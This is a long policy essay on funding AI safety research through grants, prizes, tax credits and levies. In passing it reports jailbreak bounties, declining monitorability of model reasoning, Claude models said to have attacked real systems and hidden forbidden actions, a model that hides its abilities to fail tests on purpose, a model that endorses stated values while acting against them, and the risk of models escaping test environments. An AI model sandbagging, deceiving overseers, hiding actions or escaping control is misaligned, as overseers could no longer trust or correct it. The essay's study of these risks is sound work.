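Both analyses treat extinction as the sum of many individual deaths. Chevalier accepts that this may be a reasonable standard but doubts that the public applies it. She looked at US spending on deflecting asteroids, which could also destroy a city or a civilization. By her rough estimate, spending about $3 billion lowered the chance of Americans being wiped out over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That is about $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

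At Chevalier's figure, spending $100 billion on AI safety would have to cut the risk by about 0.04 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 0.003. But low spending on asteroids doesn't prove that Americans value their lives less in this case. Her calculation assumes that another dollar would have achieved as much as the earlier ones. If the program had already done the most useful work, the low spending shows only that the work was cheap. Chevalier also suggests that voters may find very small probabilities hard to judge, which would make past spending a poor guide to what they want.

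Economists mostly estimate the $10 million figure from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1% risk is 100 times as large. People can't pay more than they have, so willingness to pay can't keep rising in proportion to the risk. Jones allows for this by assuming that each dollar of lost consumption reduces well-being more as spending grows. The figure also covers only individual deaths, whereas extinction would end every culture and prevent all future lives.

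A national calculation counts only the country's own citizens. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the global risk by 0.1 percentage points. It is too expensive for the US alone on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. Chevalier warns that each country would prefer to let the others pay, and that poorer ones might speed up their own AI development if rich ones slowed down.

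### Research or slower deployment

Jones models a single kind of spending, called mitigation, and doesn't specify what the money buys. In his talk he asked whether it should mean slowing down and investing in safety research, or concentrating on narrow AI for purposes such as medicine. The economist Joshua Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He also doubts that such an AI would want to kill everyone. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect the pace of AI development, so it is hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice.

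The model leaves out the harm that delaying AI could do, because Jones assumes that income doesn't depend on mitigation. In earlier work he asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raised growth to 10% a year. People for whom extra consumption quickly loses its appeal should accept about 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates, they should accept around 25%, because they would be less likely to die of other causes. A slowdown that postponed cures would therefore lead to more deaths as well as lower output.

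Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows how the two approaches can be combined, since moving compute to safety research either leaves less for customers or delays better models. In his main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received before AI surpasses top experts. Moving that compute to safety research, most heavily at the start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The percentages are again illustrative, but the loss of services is real and would not appear in a research grant.

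The 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 comparison was also mostly lost output rather than funding for scientists. A large optimal total for AI could likewise consist mainly of lost sales and delayed products.

Suppose the best total for the US were $100 billion a year. It might include $5 billion for research, $15 billion for testing, computer security and defenses against engineered diseases, and $80 billion of income lost because companies release some models later. The government should add to each part only while another dollar there does more good than it would elsewhere. If the research field could not use more than $5 billion well, the next billion would do more good in testing, so research spending should stop at $5 billion even if the country was still spending far less than $100 billion in total.

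## How much more money could safety research use well?

By the end of 2027, technical safety research could probably make good use of $0.5 billion to $1.6 billion a year, depending mostly on how much compute each researcher needs. Donors have found projects faster than they expected, and the largest donor now complains more about a shortage of people than a shortage of money. In other sciences, sudden increases in funding raised pay and supported somewhat weaker projects, though most of the extra research still seems to have been worth its cost. AI agents may ease the shortage of people, which would shift more of the money to compute. Nobody yet knows how much any of this lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

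### What a grant has to buy

If a donor gave a new laboratory $10 million a year to study whether AI models deceive their overseers, the money would pay for about 28 technical employees, at the think tank IFP's figure of $350,000 each. But few researchers have led such a project, and newcomers need one of them as a supervisor. If the laboratory hires its leaders from another safety group, the field gains little.

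The donor also needs someone who can judge proposals, and the laboratory needs compute and suitable models. Anyone with an account can test a released model's outputs, but studying its internal computations requires its weights (the numbers it learned in training), which OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their best models. Outsiders can study open-weight models instead, but these may behave differently from the strongest models.

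Access to unreleased models depends on the developer's permission, so a donor can't simply buy it. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is trying to encourage such access by offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million to whoever starts inspections in which frontier developers help check each other for security risks before a release.

Researchers also disagree about what to study, and it can take years to find out who was right. Money removes some of these limits much faster than others. A laboratory can rent more compute within months, but training someone to lead a research group takes years. The field could therefore use far more money well ten years from now than next year.

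### When research money raises pay

Salaries make up most research spending, and the number of trained scientists changes slowly. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that much of any increase in public funding therefore goes to higher pay for people already in the field. He compared federal research spending with the wages that scientists and engineers reported in a national survey.

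Pay rose noticeably in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, adds that the data ran from 1968 to 1994, and that civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, got no such raise. That contrast makes a general boom in engineers' pay a less likely explanation for the result.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what public research money achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. A program that seemed to buy $150 million of research would then have bought only $100 million to $115 million. Companies without federal money also had to match the higher wages that federal funding caused, so they could afford less research.

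*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) is more encouraging. It found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to spend 4.3% more of their own money on research. Companies also employed more research staff, while wages rose only a little. The study covered 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years, and French companies from 1980 to 2015. Because governments may fund industries that were about to expand anyway, the economists needed changes in funding that had other causes. They took each country's changes in total defense research spending, which mostly follow wars and politics, and divided them among industries in fixed proportions.

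The results can be reconciled because one industry can hire engineers from another even if the country's total supply is fixed. AI safety is a small field next to a very large one, and it can recruit from machine learning, mathematics and physics. But it has to compete with AI companies on pay, and Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher salaries.

Raising pay to attract newcomers costs more than their salaries. If a laboratory with 20 researchers on $300,000 has to offer $400,000 to recruit five more, and raises everyone else's pay to match, its salary bill rises by $4 million, from $6 million to $10 million, or $800,000 per additional researcher.

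### When a health budget doubled

Between 1998 and 2003, the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, grew from about $14 billion to $27 billion. That was a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of research. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008), found no matching surge in results. American laboratories published more biomedical papers each year, but the number had already been rising steadily. The two economists acknowledge that nobody can be certain whether slower budget growth would have produced more results.

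The worst problems came when the growth stopped. By 2007, the NIH's budget had fallen 10.9% from its peak after adjusting for research costs. During the boom, laboratories had taken on many graduate students and junior researchers, who now competed for too few permanent posts. The NIH cut the number of new awards by 20% between 2003 and 2006, yet applications increased because scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied more often. By 2007, researchers who won an award were submitting about two proposals to get it.

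Freeman and Van Reenen write that the fall in the NIH's budget largely undid its doubling, which seems too strong. By their own price index, the NIH still spent nearly 50% more in 2007 than in 1998. Most of the damage came from the growth stopping suddenly, because people had planned their careers around it continuing.

Their explanation is that faster expansion causes disproportionately more disruption. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people hired in a year, hiring 40 researchers in one year causes four times as much disruption as hiring ten a year for four years. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that funders add money to each grant, which universities would save and spend on their laboratories when budgets level off. Such a reserve could help safety researchers, since more than half of their outside funding comes from one couple's fortune.

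A second episode at the NIH shows how good the additional projects were. The 2009 stimulus law gave the agency $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of a regular budget of $25 billion to $30 billion a year. The NIH spent part of it on proposals that reviewers had rated highly but the agency had been unable to afford. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared these with projects funded from the regular budget.

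The additional projects' papers had 13.8% less impact per dollar, measured by citations. The projects were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper among the most-cited 5%, but no more likely to produce nothing. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for features an NIH reviewer can see in advance, such as the size of the team and its recent grants. Someone judging a three-month-old safety organization has much less information of this kind.

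Clancy, in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, uses this study and several others to estimate that another dollar of public research brings $2 to $5 in economic growth, compared with about $5.50 for the average dollar of all research. He warns that there is no good evidence on very large increases, and doubts that a tenfold increase in research spending could still earn a good return. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety are on course to grow sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so the history of medical research is only a loose guide.

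### What happened when safety funding grew

Coefficient Giving found many of its new projects quickly. Twelve days after first talking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, it approved $10 million for an institute he founded that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it.

Some established groups are expanding just as fast. Epoch AI's latest grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years, and the group is roughly tripling its capacity. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the nonprofit's plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

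Other funders spent more than they had planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. Jaan Tallinn's share alone was $34 million, so a second donor's arrival can't explain the whole increase. Lightcone Commons, a newer pooled fund, raised its estimate for its first round from $15–25 million to about $45 million. Funders clearly had no trouble finding proposals they liked. The quality of the work is harder to judge because most of these grants are less than a year old.

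The main shortage is of grantmakers, as Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving described in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If the organization hired one fewer, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving had already closed one call for proposals to free up staff. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI grant teams, so a budget of $1 billion comes to about $23 million per person.

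His post was a job advertisement. One reader, who had sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organizations that could each use another $10 million and asked why funding them required scarce experts. Muehlhauser replied that some groups wanted a wider mix of donors, some would use more money well but less well than the alternatives, and some were still waiting for review. He also said that his team would spend much of its added staff time finding people to start new organizations, which takes far longer than judging applications.

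Small projects still lack money. In 2026, the website grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding them at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million, a tiny fraction of the larger donors' budgets.

Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* in September 2026 to address the shortage of founders. The program offers $200,000 to $2 million to people starting out, $2 million to $20 million to organizations at the next stage, and $20 million to more than $200 million to those ready to grow large. It also pays a bounty for referring a successful founder. Its organizers point out that aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors, but AI had no equivalent until recently. Muehlhauser's list of gaps included a credible scorecard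 for AI companies, better tools for monitoring models' reasoning, and more outside auditors.

Not all of that is research, and the net gain depends on where the founders come from. Coefficient Giving hopes many will come from frontier developers. An engineer who leaves capabilities research to found an auditing group adds a person to the field, but an alignment researcher who founds one leaves an alignment position to fill.

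### Can AI agents do the work?

Anthropic has already automated one kind of safety work that used to take hundreds of people. It pays outsiders a bounty for finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the filters meant to stop its models from helping with weapons. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks as well as all the bounty hunters combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it succeeded in October, three months early, after comparing the system with bounties run on its biological-weapons filters since April.

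AI agents are well suited to searching for jailbreaks because it is easy to check whether a prompt got past the filter. An agent studying deception could run a hundred experiments overnight, but a person would still have to decide whether those experiments tested the right thing. Researchers would also have to consider whether the agent was trustworthy, which is partly what the experiments are meant to test. For now, agents probably save researchers more time on running experiments than on choosing and interpreting them.

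Even so, agents could greatly increase what a laboratory can spend. A laboratory with 20 researchers, each costing $350,000 in pay and overheads and using $100,000 of compute, spends $9 million a year. If agents let each researcher run ten times as many experiments at the same cost per experiment, annual spending would triple to $27 million without any new hires, and about three-quarters of it would go to compute.

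The same arithmetic gives a rough limit for the whole field. Stephen McAleese counted about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025, including those at AI companies. If that number doubled by the end of 2027, their pay and compute would cost $540 million a year at the lower level of compute and $1.6 billion at the higher one. Spending $100 billion a year on the same 1,200 people would come to $83 million each. A budget that large could make sense only if most of it went to compute or to things other than research.

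### Does the research make AI safer?

Funders would like to pay for results, but a better score on a safety test may not show that safety research has produced any. Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety scores rose with general capability and training compute. A donor who paid to raise one of those scores might have seen the same improvement in the next model without paying.

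Those results describe the models and tests of 2024. Some newer measures don't have this problem, because they tend to get worse as models improve. One is monitorability, or how well an overseer can catch bad behavior by reading a model's answers and written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that trend reversed after a research program, greater model capability alone would be unlikely to explain the change.

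Anthropic's comparison with bounty hunters is also useful because it sets a human standard that doesn't depend on a benchmark. But it measures how well the company finds weaknesses, and users are safer only once the company fixes them.

Any of these measures translates into a lower chance of catastrophe only if the method works on future models, developers adopt it, and it stops a disaster that nothing else would have stopped. If a project has a 20% chance of producing a working method, that method has a 50% chance of being adopted, and adoption would remove 1% of the total risk, then the project removes 0.1% of the risk on average. Experts could easily disagree tenfold about each of the three inputs.

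### Interpretability changes course

Experts also change their minds about which research is worth doing. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team was now focusing on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect bad intentions that a model never puts into words and to trace the causes of unwanted behavior.

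Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, so the company needed investigators. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

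A donor who had promised ten years of funding for complete reverse-engineering would now be supporting a program that two leading teams have made a lower priority. That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. Both teams work for companies with products to protect, which gives them a reason to prefer quick results, and long-term work that companies abandon may be exactly what a philanthropist should fund. But the donor would be going against the judgment of some of the best-informed people in the field.

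Short grants would let funders follow such changes, but the NIH's experience shows how much unstable funding harms careers. Funders could get some flexibility and some stability by promising good researchers several years of support and letting them choose and change what they study.

### The case for spending anyway

Returns on research funding can decline and still be good. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied large changes in five federal agencies' research budgets since the Second World War and estimated returns of 140% to 210% on spending outside defense. They measured business productivity rather than disaster prevention, but their finding is evidence against the idea that governments generally run out of worthwhile research to fund.

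Advocates of spending quickly also argue that time is scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving thinks AI may transform society within a few years, and that organizations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. Gradual growth is cheaper when a field has decades ahead of it, but a laboratory that reaches its ideal size in 2032 is too late to help with the most dangerous systems if they arrive in 2029.

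The stakes can justify a lot of waste. By the same break-even test that requires $100 billion to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 34,000, a $50 million program has to lower it by only 1 in 68 million. Hardly anyone could show that a serious project falls short of that. The argument is therefore weak as a guide for funders, because it would approve almost any project and can't help them choose between projects.

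Some projects may do harm. A reader of Muehlhauser's post remarked that Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight. Research that makes models easier to control can also make them easier to sell, as human-feedback training did. More money therefore increases the need for people who can recognize such projects before funding them, and Coefficient Giving has had trouble hiring those people.

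## Can governments fund it through grants, prizes and tax credits?

Governments already fund outside safety research through grants. Grants probably suit this research best because expert reviewers can judge work that is hard to define in a law or a contract. A tax credit would let companies choose the projects and reward them for relabeling product work as safety research. Prizes work for results that a judge can check, such as a repaired software flaw, but work badly for determining whether a model has the goals its developer intended.

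### Who chooses, who takes the risk and when the money arrives

| Instrument | Who chooses the work | Who loses if it fails | When the government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Reviewers, from researchers' proposals | The government | Before or during the work |
| Tax credit | The company | Mostly the company; the government loses its share | After the company has spent the money, whatever the result |
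| Prize | Researchers, working toward a goal the funder sets | Researchers | After someone reaches the goal |
| Advance purchase commitment | Companies, working to the buyer's specification | Companies | As they deliver the product |

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy something not yet on sale, at a price fixed in advance, if it meets a specification.

The timing of payment largely determines who can take part. A university laboratory can't pay salaries this year from a prize it might win in three years, and it usually owes no tax for a credit to reduce. A large AI company can wait for payment, but it may not want outside reviewers to choose its projects.

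### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants and put the total at £27 million, or about $35 million.

Only part of that is public money. The backers include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic funds such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection and only let the fund support more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. Companies can therefore pay for research on the kind of product they make without choosing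 who does it.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Researchers could also get computing time, and the technology news site DIGIT reported at the launch that up to £5 million of cloud credits would be available. Canada's part was smaller. Four Canadian projects received $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One project uses the statistics of rare events to estimate how often a model fails in ways that ordinary testing would never catch.

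Two early papers give an idea of what the money buys. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study an AI that can hide its abilities during a test but can't fake abilities it lacks. A user tests the system and then decides which actions to allow it. Her best policy depends on whether more capable systems are better or worse aligned, which the mathematics can't determine for real models. If they are better aligned, she can offer them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their abilities, and she does as well as if she knew everything about them. If they are worse aligned, she would want to restrict them more, which gives them a reason to fail the test on purpose. She then does best to ignore the test and give every system the same permissions.

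The second paper, Baines, Bostock and colleagues' *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), reports experiments on midtraining, which means giving a model large numbers of documents about the values it should have before teaching it specific tasks. The researchers gave one model documents about a fictional shipping charter, then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit, it followed the charter 13% of the time.

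Baines and colleagues warn that AI companies may use midtraining differently. Even so, grants can produce this sort of result where the market may not, since a developer that relied on midtraining would have little commercial reason to publish its weaknesses.

The fund was slow by the standards of private donors. UK AISI's *How to apply* gives September 10, 2025 as the deadline, so applicants waited about five months for the announcement. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Coefficient Giving took six weeks from first conversation to confirming its grant to Resolution, the new alignment organization. That grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs, which gives the donor some protection against failure.

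Competing for funding also takes researchers' time. If each first application took one week to write, the roughly 740 unsuccessful ones took about 15 researcher-years in total. That is tolerable next to the 180 researcher-years that £27 million would buy at £150,000 each. Asking only the shortlisted teams for full proposals kept the time spent on applications down.

A bigger weakness is that the program may not continue. In February, UK AISI promised another round for the summer. Its later page, *The Alignment Project*, says a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Some researchers on its alignment team, which advised grant recipients, left to found Resolution, and their departure may have made a second round harder to run.

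### Other public programs

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, announced a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI in 2024. It aims to produce mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do in a defined setting, such as managing a power grid. UK AISI has run smaller schemes, including 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on (UK AISI, *Strengthening AI Resilience*) and a £5 million fund with the same maximum grant (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*).

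In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) started a $20 million program on safe machine learning in 2023, partly with money from Coefficient Giving. The federal government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defense in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. A national commission had recommended $16 billion for that year.

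A newer NSF program, run by the Laude Institute, combines grants with a contest. Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Oh Laude-y!* that the NSF is contributing $17.25 million. Eight teams get $250,000 each and six months to develop their ideas, then compete for $10 million. Bak-Coleman, a critic of the program, compares it to a startup accelerator and thinks its list of topics favors industry. This isn't a safety program, but its design would suit safety research better than a pure prize because even losing teams can pay their staff while they compete.

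### Does public money replace private money?

Moretti and colleagues found that government research funding led companies to spend more of their own money, but grants to individual companies have a mixed record. Scott Wallsten's *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (2000) found that American grants to small technology companies replaced, dollar for dollar, money the companies would have spent anyway. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared companies that narrowly won a Department of Energy grant with those that narrowly missed one. It found that an early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, with a stronger effect for companies short of cash.

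Grants therefore seem to add most when the recipient could not have paid for the work itself, which favors universities and new nonprofits over frontier developers. CSIS similarly argues that, in AI, public money funds early ideas that companies later build on, and it names interpretability as a subject that companies underfund. Its evidence is historical, however. Federal agencies funded early chatbots and neural networks, but that doesn't show how much companies would spend in response to a new grant.

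Public money for safety research is more likely to displace philanthropy than company spending. Coefficient Giving and the Alignment Project both supported Baines and colleagues' work, and either might have paid for all of it. UK AISI has tried to screen for this by asking, in its *AISI Challenge Fund*, for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants have an obvious reason to say their work qualifies, so the condition does little unless reviewers also ask other funders what they plan to support. Even full displacement isn't always a waste, because the philanthropist can fund another project instead.

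### A higher tax credit for safety research

Many governments let companies subtract part of their research spending from their tax bills. A safety credit would do the same at a higher rate. Suppose the ordinary credit is 10% and the safety credit is 30%. A developer spends $50 million on safety research and $40 million on tuning its chatbot, which also counts as research. It spends another $10 million on safety because of the higher rate, but it may also report the chatbot work as safety research to claim that rate.

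| | Before the change | Honest response | Response with relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual safety research | $50 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Reported safety research | $50 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| Total credit, including chatbot work | $9 million | $22 million | $30 million |
| Public cost of each added dollar of safety research | – | $1.30 | $2.10 |

Even without relabeling, the credit costs the public more than a dollar per added dollar, because the higher rate also applies to the $50 million the company was already spending. If the government paid the higher rate only on growth above last year's level, an honest increase would cost 30 cents per added dollar, but relabeling would raise that to $1.10. This limit saves money but makes relabeling matter more, because the relabeled chatbot work would count as growth.

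A credit also does little for a company that owes no tax. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported operating losses in the past two years, so a credit would have changed their budgets only if the government paid it in cash or let them save it for profitable years.

### What Britain and China found

The best evidence that research credits can work comes from Britain. In 2008 the government extended a generous tax relief for small and medium-sized companies to larger ones by raising the asset limit from €43 million to €86 million. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2023) compared companies just below the new limit with those just above it. It used assets from 2007, before the change took effect, so companies could not have adjusted their size to qualify. Companies just below the limit roughly doubled their research spending and filed about 60% more patents.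 Other companies working on similar technologies also patented more, which suggests spillovers.

The increase in patents makes it unlikely that the companies had only relabelled other costs as research. But these were fairly small businesses, and many were probably short of cash. Anthropic has plenty of cash, so a shortage of it doesn't limit the company's safety research. The British relief also attracted many bad claims. The tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for about £1.1 billion, or 17%, of the cost of research reliefs in 2020–21.

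China offered a larger reward with a sharper cutoff. A company that spent enough on research, between 3% and 6% of sales depending on its size, could pay 15% tax on its profits instead of 25%. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen et al., 2021) found that many companies reported spending just enough to qualify. Their administrative costs fell abruptly at the same cutoff, suggesting that they had relabeled ordinary expenses as research. The paper estimated that about 24% of reported research was relabeled. The rest was real and raised productivity, so the paper concluded that the program could still be worthwhile if other companies benefited even modestly from the research.

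### Why safety research is easier to relabel

An AI developer could mislabel its spending more easily than the Chinese companies that presented office costs as research, because it would only have to present other research as safety research. The same engineers may do both on the same computers, so a tax inspector who found them at work might not be able to tell which kind they were doing.

The inspector would also have no agreed test for what counts as safety research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that this is true even within a single field such as interpretability. Official definitions don't supply a test either. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* accepts projects on how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions. That is a sensible guide for reviewers who will read each proposal, but a company could use the same wording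 to claim tax credits for nearly everyone who trains its chatbot to refuse harmful requests.

A narrower credit would be safer. The government could pay the higher rate only on money that companies give to independent universities and nonprofits for research that the recipients publish. The recipients would have no chatbot to tune, and an inspector could check a company's claim against their accounts. Companies could still steer the money toward work they find useful, and the credit would not help research that needs access to unreleased models unless companies also granted that access.

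### The vaccine commitment

Advance purchase commitments avoid relabeling because the buyer pays for a product, regardless of how the seller describes its costs. The best-known example is a commitment to buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies had little reason to build factories to supply poor countries that could not pay much. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to raise the price companies received.

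The commitment worked in four steps:

1. An independent committee checked each vaccine against a specification that covered, among other things, the strains it had to protect against.
2. Manufacturers agreed to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each.
3. Poor countries decided whether to order the vaccine, and contributed to its cost.
4. The fund added $3.50 per dose to the first part of each manufacturer's supply.

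*Advance Market Commitments* (Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, 2020) reports that three vaccines had qualified and that the program had reached more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer helped develop the idea of these commitments. Nobody can observe how quickly the vaccines would have arrived without the program. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières argued that donors paid the manufacturers too much.

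The vaccine commitment is better evidence about how such promises affect production than about how they affect invention. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and the first two manufacturers to sign had nearly finished developing their new ones. Doctors also knew how to test whether such a vaccine worked. A government that promised $1.5 billion for "aligned AI" would have no nearly finished product to buy and no accepted way to test one.

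### Which safety results can a judge check?

Software security comes closest to the vaccine case. In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US military's research agency DARPA ran until 2025, teams built AI systems that found and repaired flaws in software. The organizers had planted many of the flaws, so they knew what the systems should find. They could run the repaired program to check whether the flaw was gone and everything else still worked. AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) listed grounds for disqualification in advance, including gaming the scoring algorithm and attacking the contest's computers.

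A mathematical proof is another good candidate, because software can check every step. The hard part is choosing what to prove, because a correct proof that a system obeys a specification is worth little if the specification leaves out the dangerous behavior.

Judges can also compare tests and tools, though they have more room to disagree. The SafeBench competition, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran with money from Schmidt Sciences, paid $250,000 in prizes for eight new safety benchmarks chosen from nearly 100 entries. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* says the judges considered how clearly each benchmark measured safety, how much good progress on it would do, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. For the second criterion, the judges had to predict future benefits, which they could not do with a score alone.

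A prize for alignment itself could go to a model that only sounds aligned. Baines and colleagues found that the model that usually chose profit still endorsed the shipping charter in conversation about as often as the model that followed it, so a judge who questioned the two would have given both the prize. A system that benefits from looking weak or obedient may also do so during the contest, as Bergemann and colleagues' sandbagging model suggests.

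A purchase commitment for monitoring tools would be more practical. A government could promise to pay for each year that a developer uses a tool that catches, say, 95% of sabotage attempts in a secret set of examples and flags no more than 1% of harmless cases. An independent laboratory would write new examples every year using the latest models, because a tool that works on today's models could fail on the next ones. Payments would stop if the tool failed the test.

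Some funders judge research after it is done instead of specifying a result in advance. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing research by the end of September 2026, according to Manifund. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney proposes a much larger version. For each of ten years, ten successive juries would each award $10 million for the work that most improved that year, for a total of $1 billion. Later juries would know more about what had mattered. But researchers would need other income for years, and Delaney acknowledges that a prize may reward work that would have happened without it.

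### A prize for inspecting rivals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $5 million to $20 million prize pays for an inspection before a model is released. Inspectors would look for risks such as the model being stolen or escaping the isolated computer system in which the company tests it. The fund is a private philanthropy, but a government could copy the design.

*公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026) explains that each inspection involves three organizations. An independent auditor from outside government starts the inspection and takes responsibility for it. A rival developer works for the auditor as a contractor, supplying experts, compute and AI systems. The developer under inspection agrees to let them in. Both developers have some reason to take part, since a model that escapes from one could harm the other and turn the public against both.

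Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for the prize. He will add one dollar for every two from other donors, up to another $5 million, so the prize will reach $20 million only if others give $10 million. That would be enough to pay a nonprofit auditor to spend months arranging an inspection, but too little to persuade a frontier developer to agree to one if it fears for its trade secrets.

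Judges can easily establish that an inspection took place, who took part and whether the auditor was independent, but not as easily whether the inspectors saw everything that mattered. Two companies that wanted good publicity could agree to a short visit and a friendly report. A stricter prize might require the auditor to choose what to examine, publish its main findings, and return to check that the company had fixed the problems. Each added condition would make the result more valuable but also give companies another reason to refuse.

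The auditor bears most of the risk, because it could negotiate for a year and get nothing if one company withdrew. The fund has set no deadline, offers to check an auditor's eligibility in advance, and will consider grants to help prepare inspections. Without such grants, only an auditor with savings could afford to try.

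## Can AI developers be required to pay for it?

Governments could require AI companies to pay for safety research. A levy spent by an independent body would probably do more for outside research than requiring companies to spend a fixed share in-house. A levy of 0.1% on the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would raise about $730 million a year, more than eight times what Britain and the US together budget for their AI institutes. Relabeling other work as safety research would also be less of a problem, because the companies would not choose the projects. American politicians have proposed many new charges on AI, but they mostly want to spend the money on workers.

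### A mandate, a levy and a tax

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research. Under a 5% spending mandate, it must put $500 million into safety research, but it picks the projects and can keep the results private. Under a 5% levy, it pays the $500 million to an independent body, which chooses outside researchers to fund.

A tax meant to discourage risky activity has a different purpose. If a 20% tax on training compute made the developer train fewer large models, the tax would have worked even if it raised little money and none of it went to safety research. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that discouraging AI use conflicts with raising revenue. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI raises less money as a result, while one that raises a lot probably does little to slow AI down. A government that mainly wants to fund research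 should therefore charge a low rate on something companies will keep doing anyway.

### The call for one-third

Leading computer scientists and other academics made the best-known proposal for a spending share in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The paper called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, with the aim of making safety funding comparable to capabilities funding.

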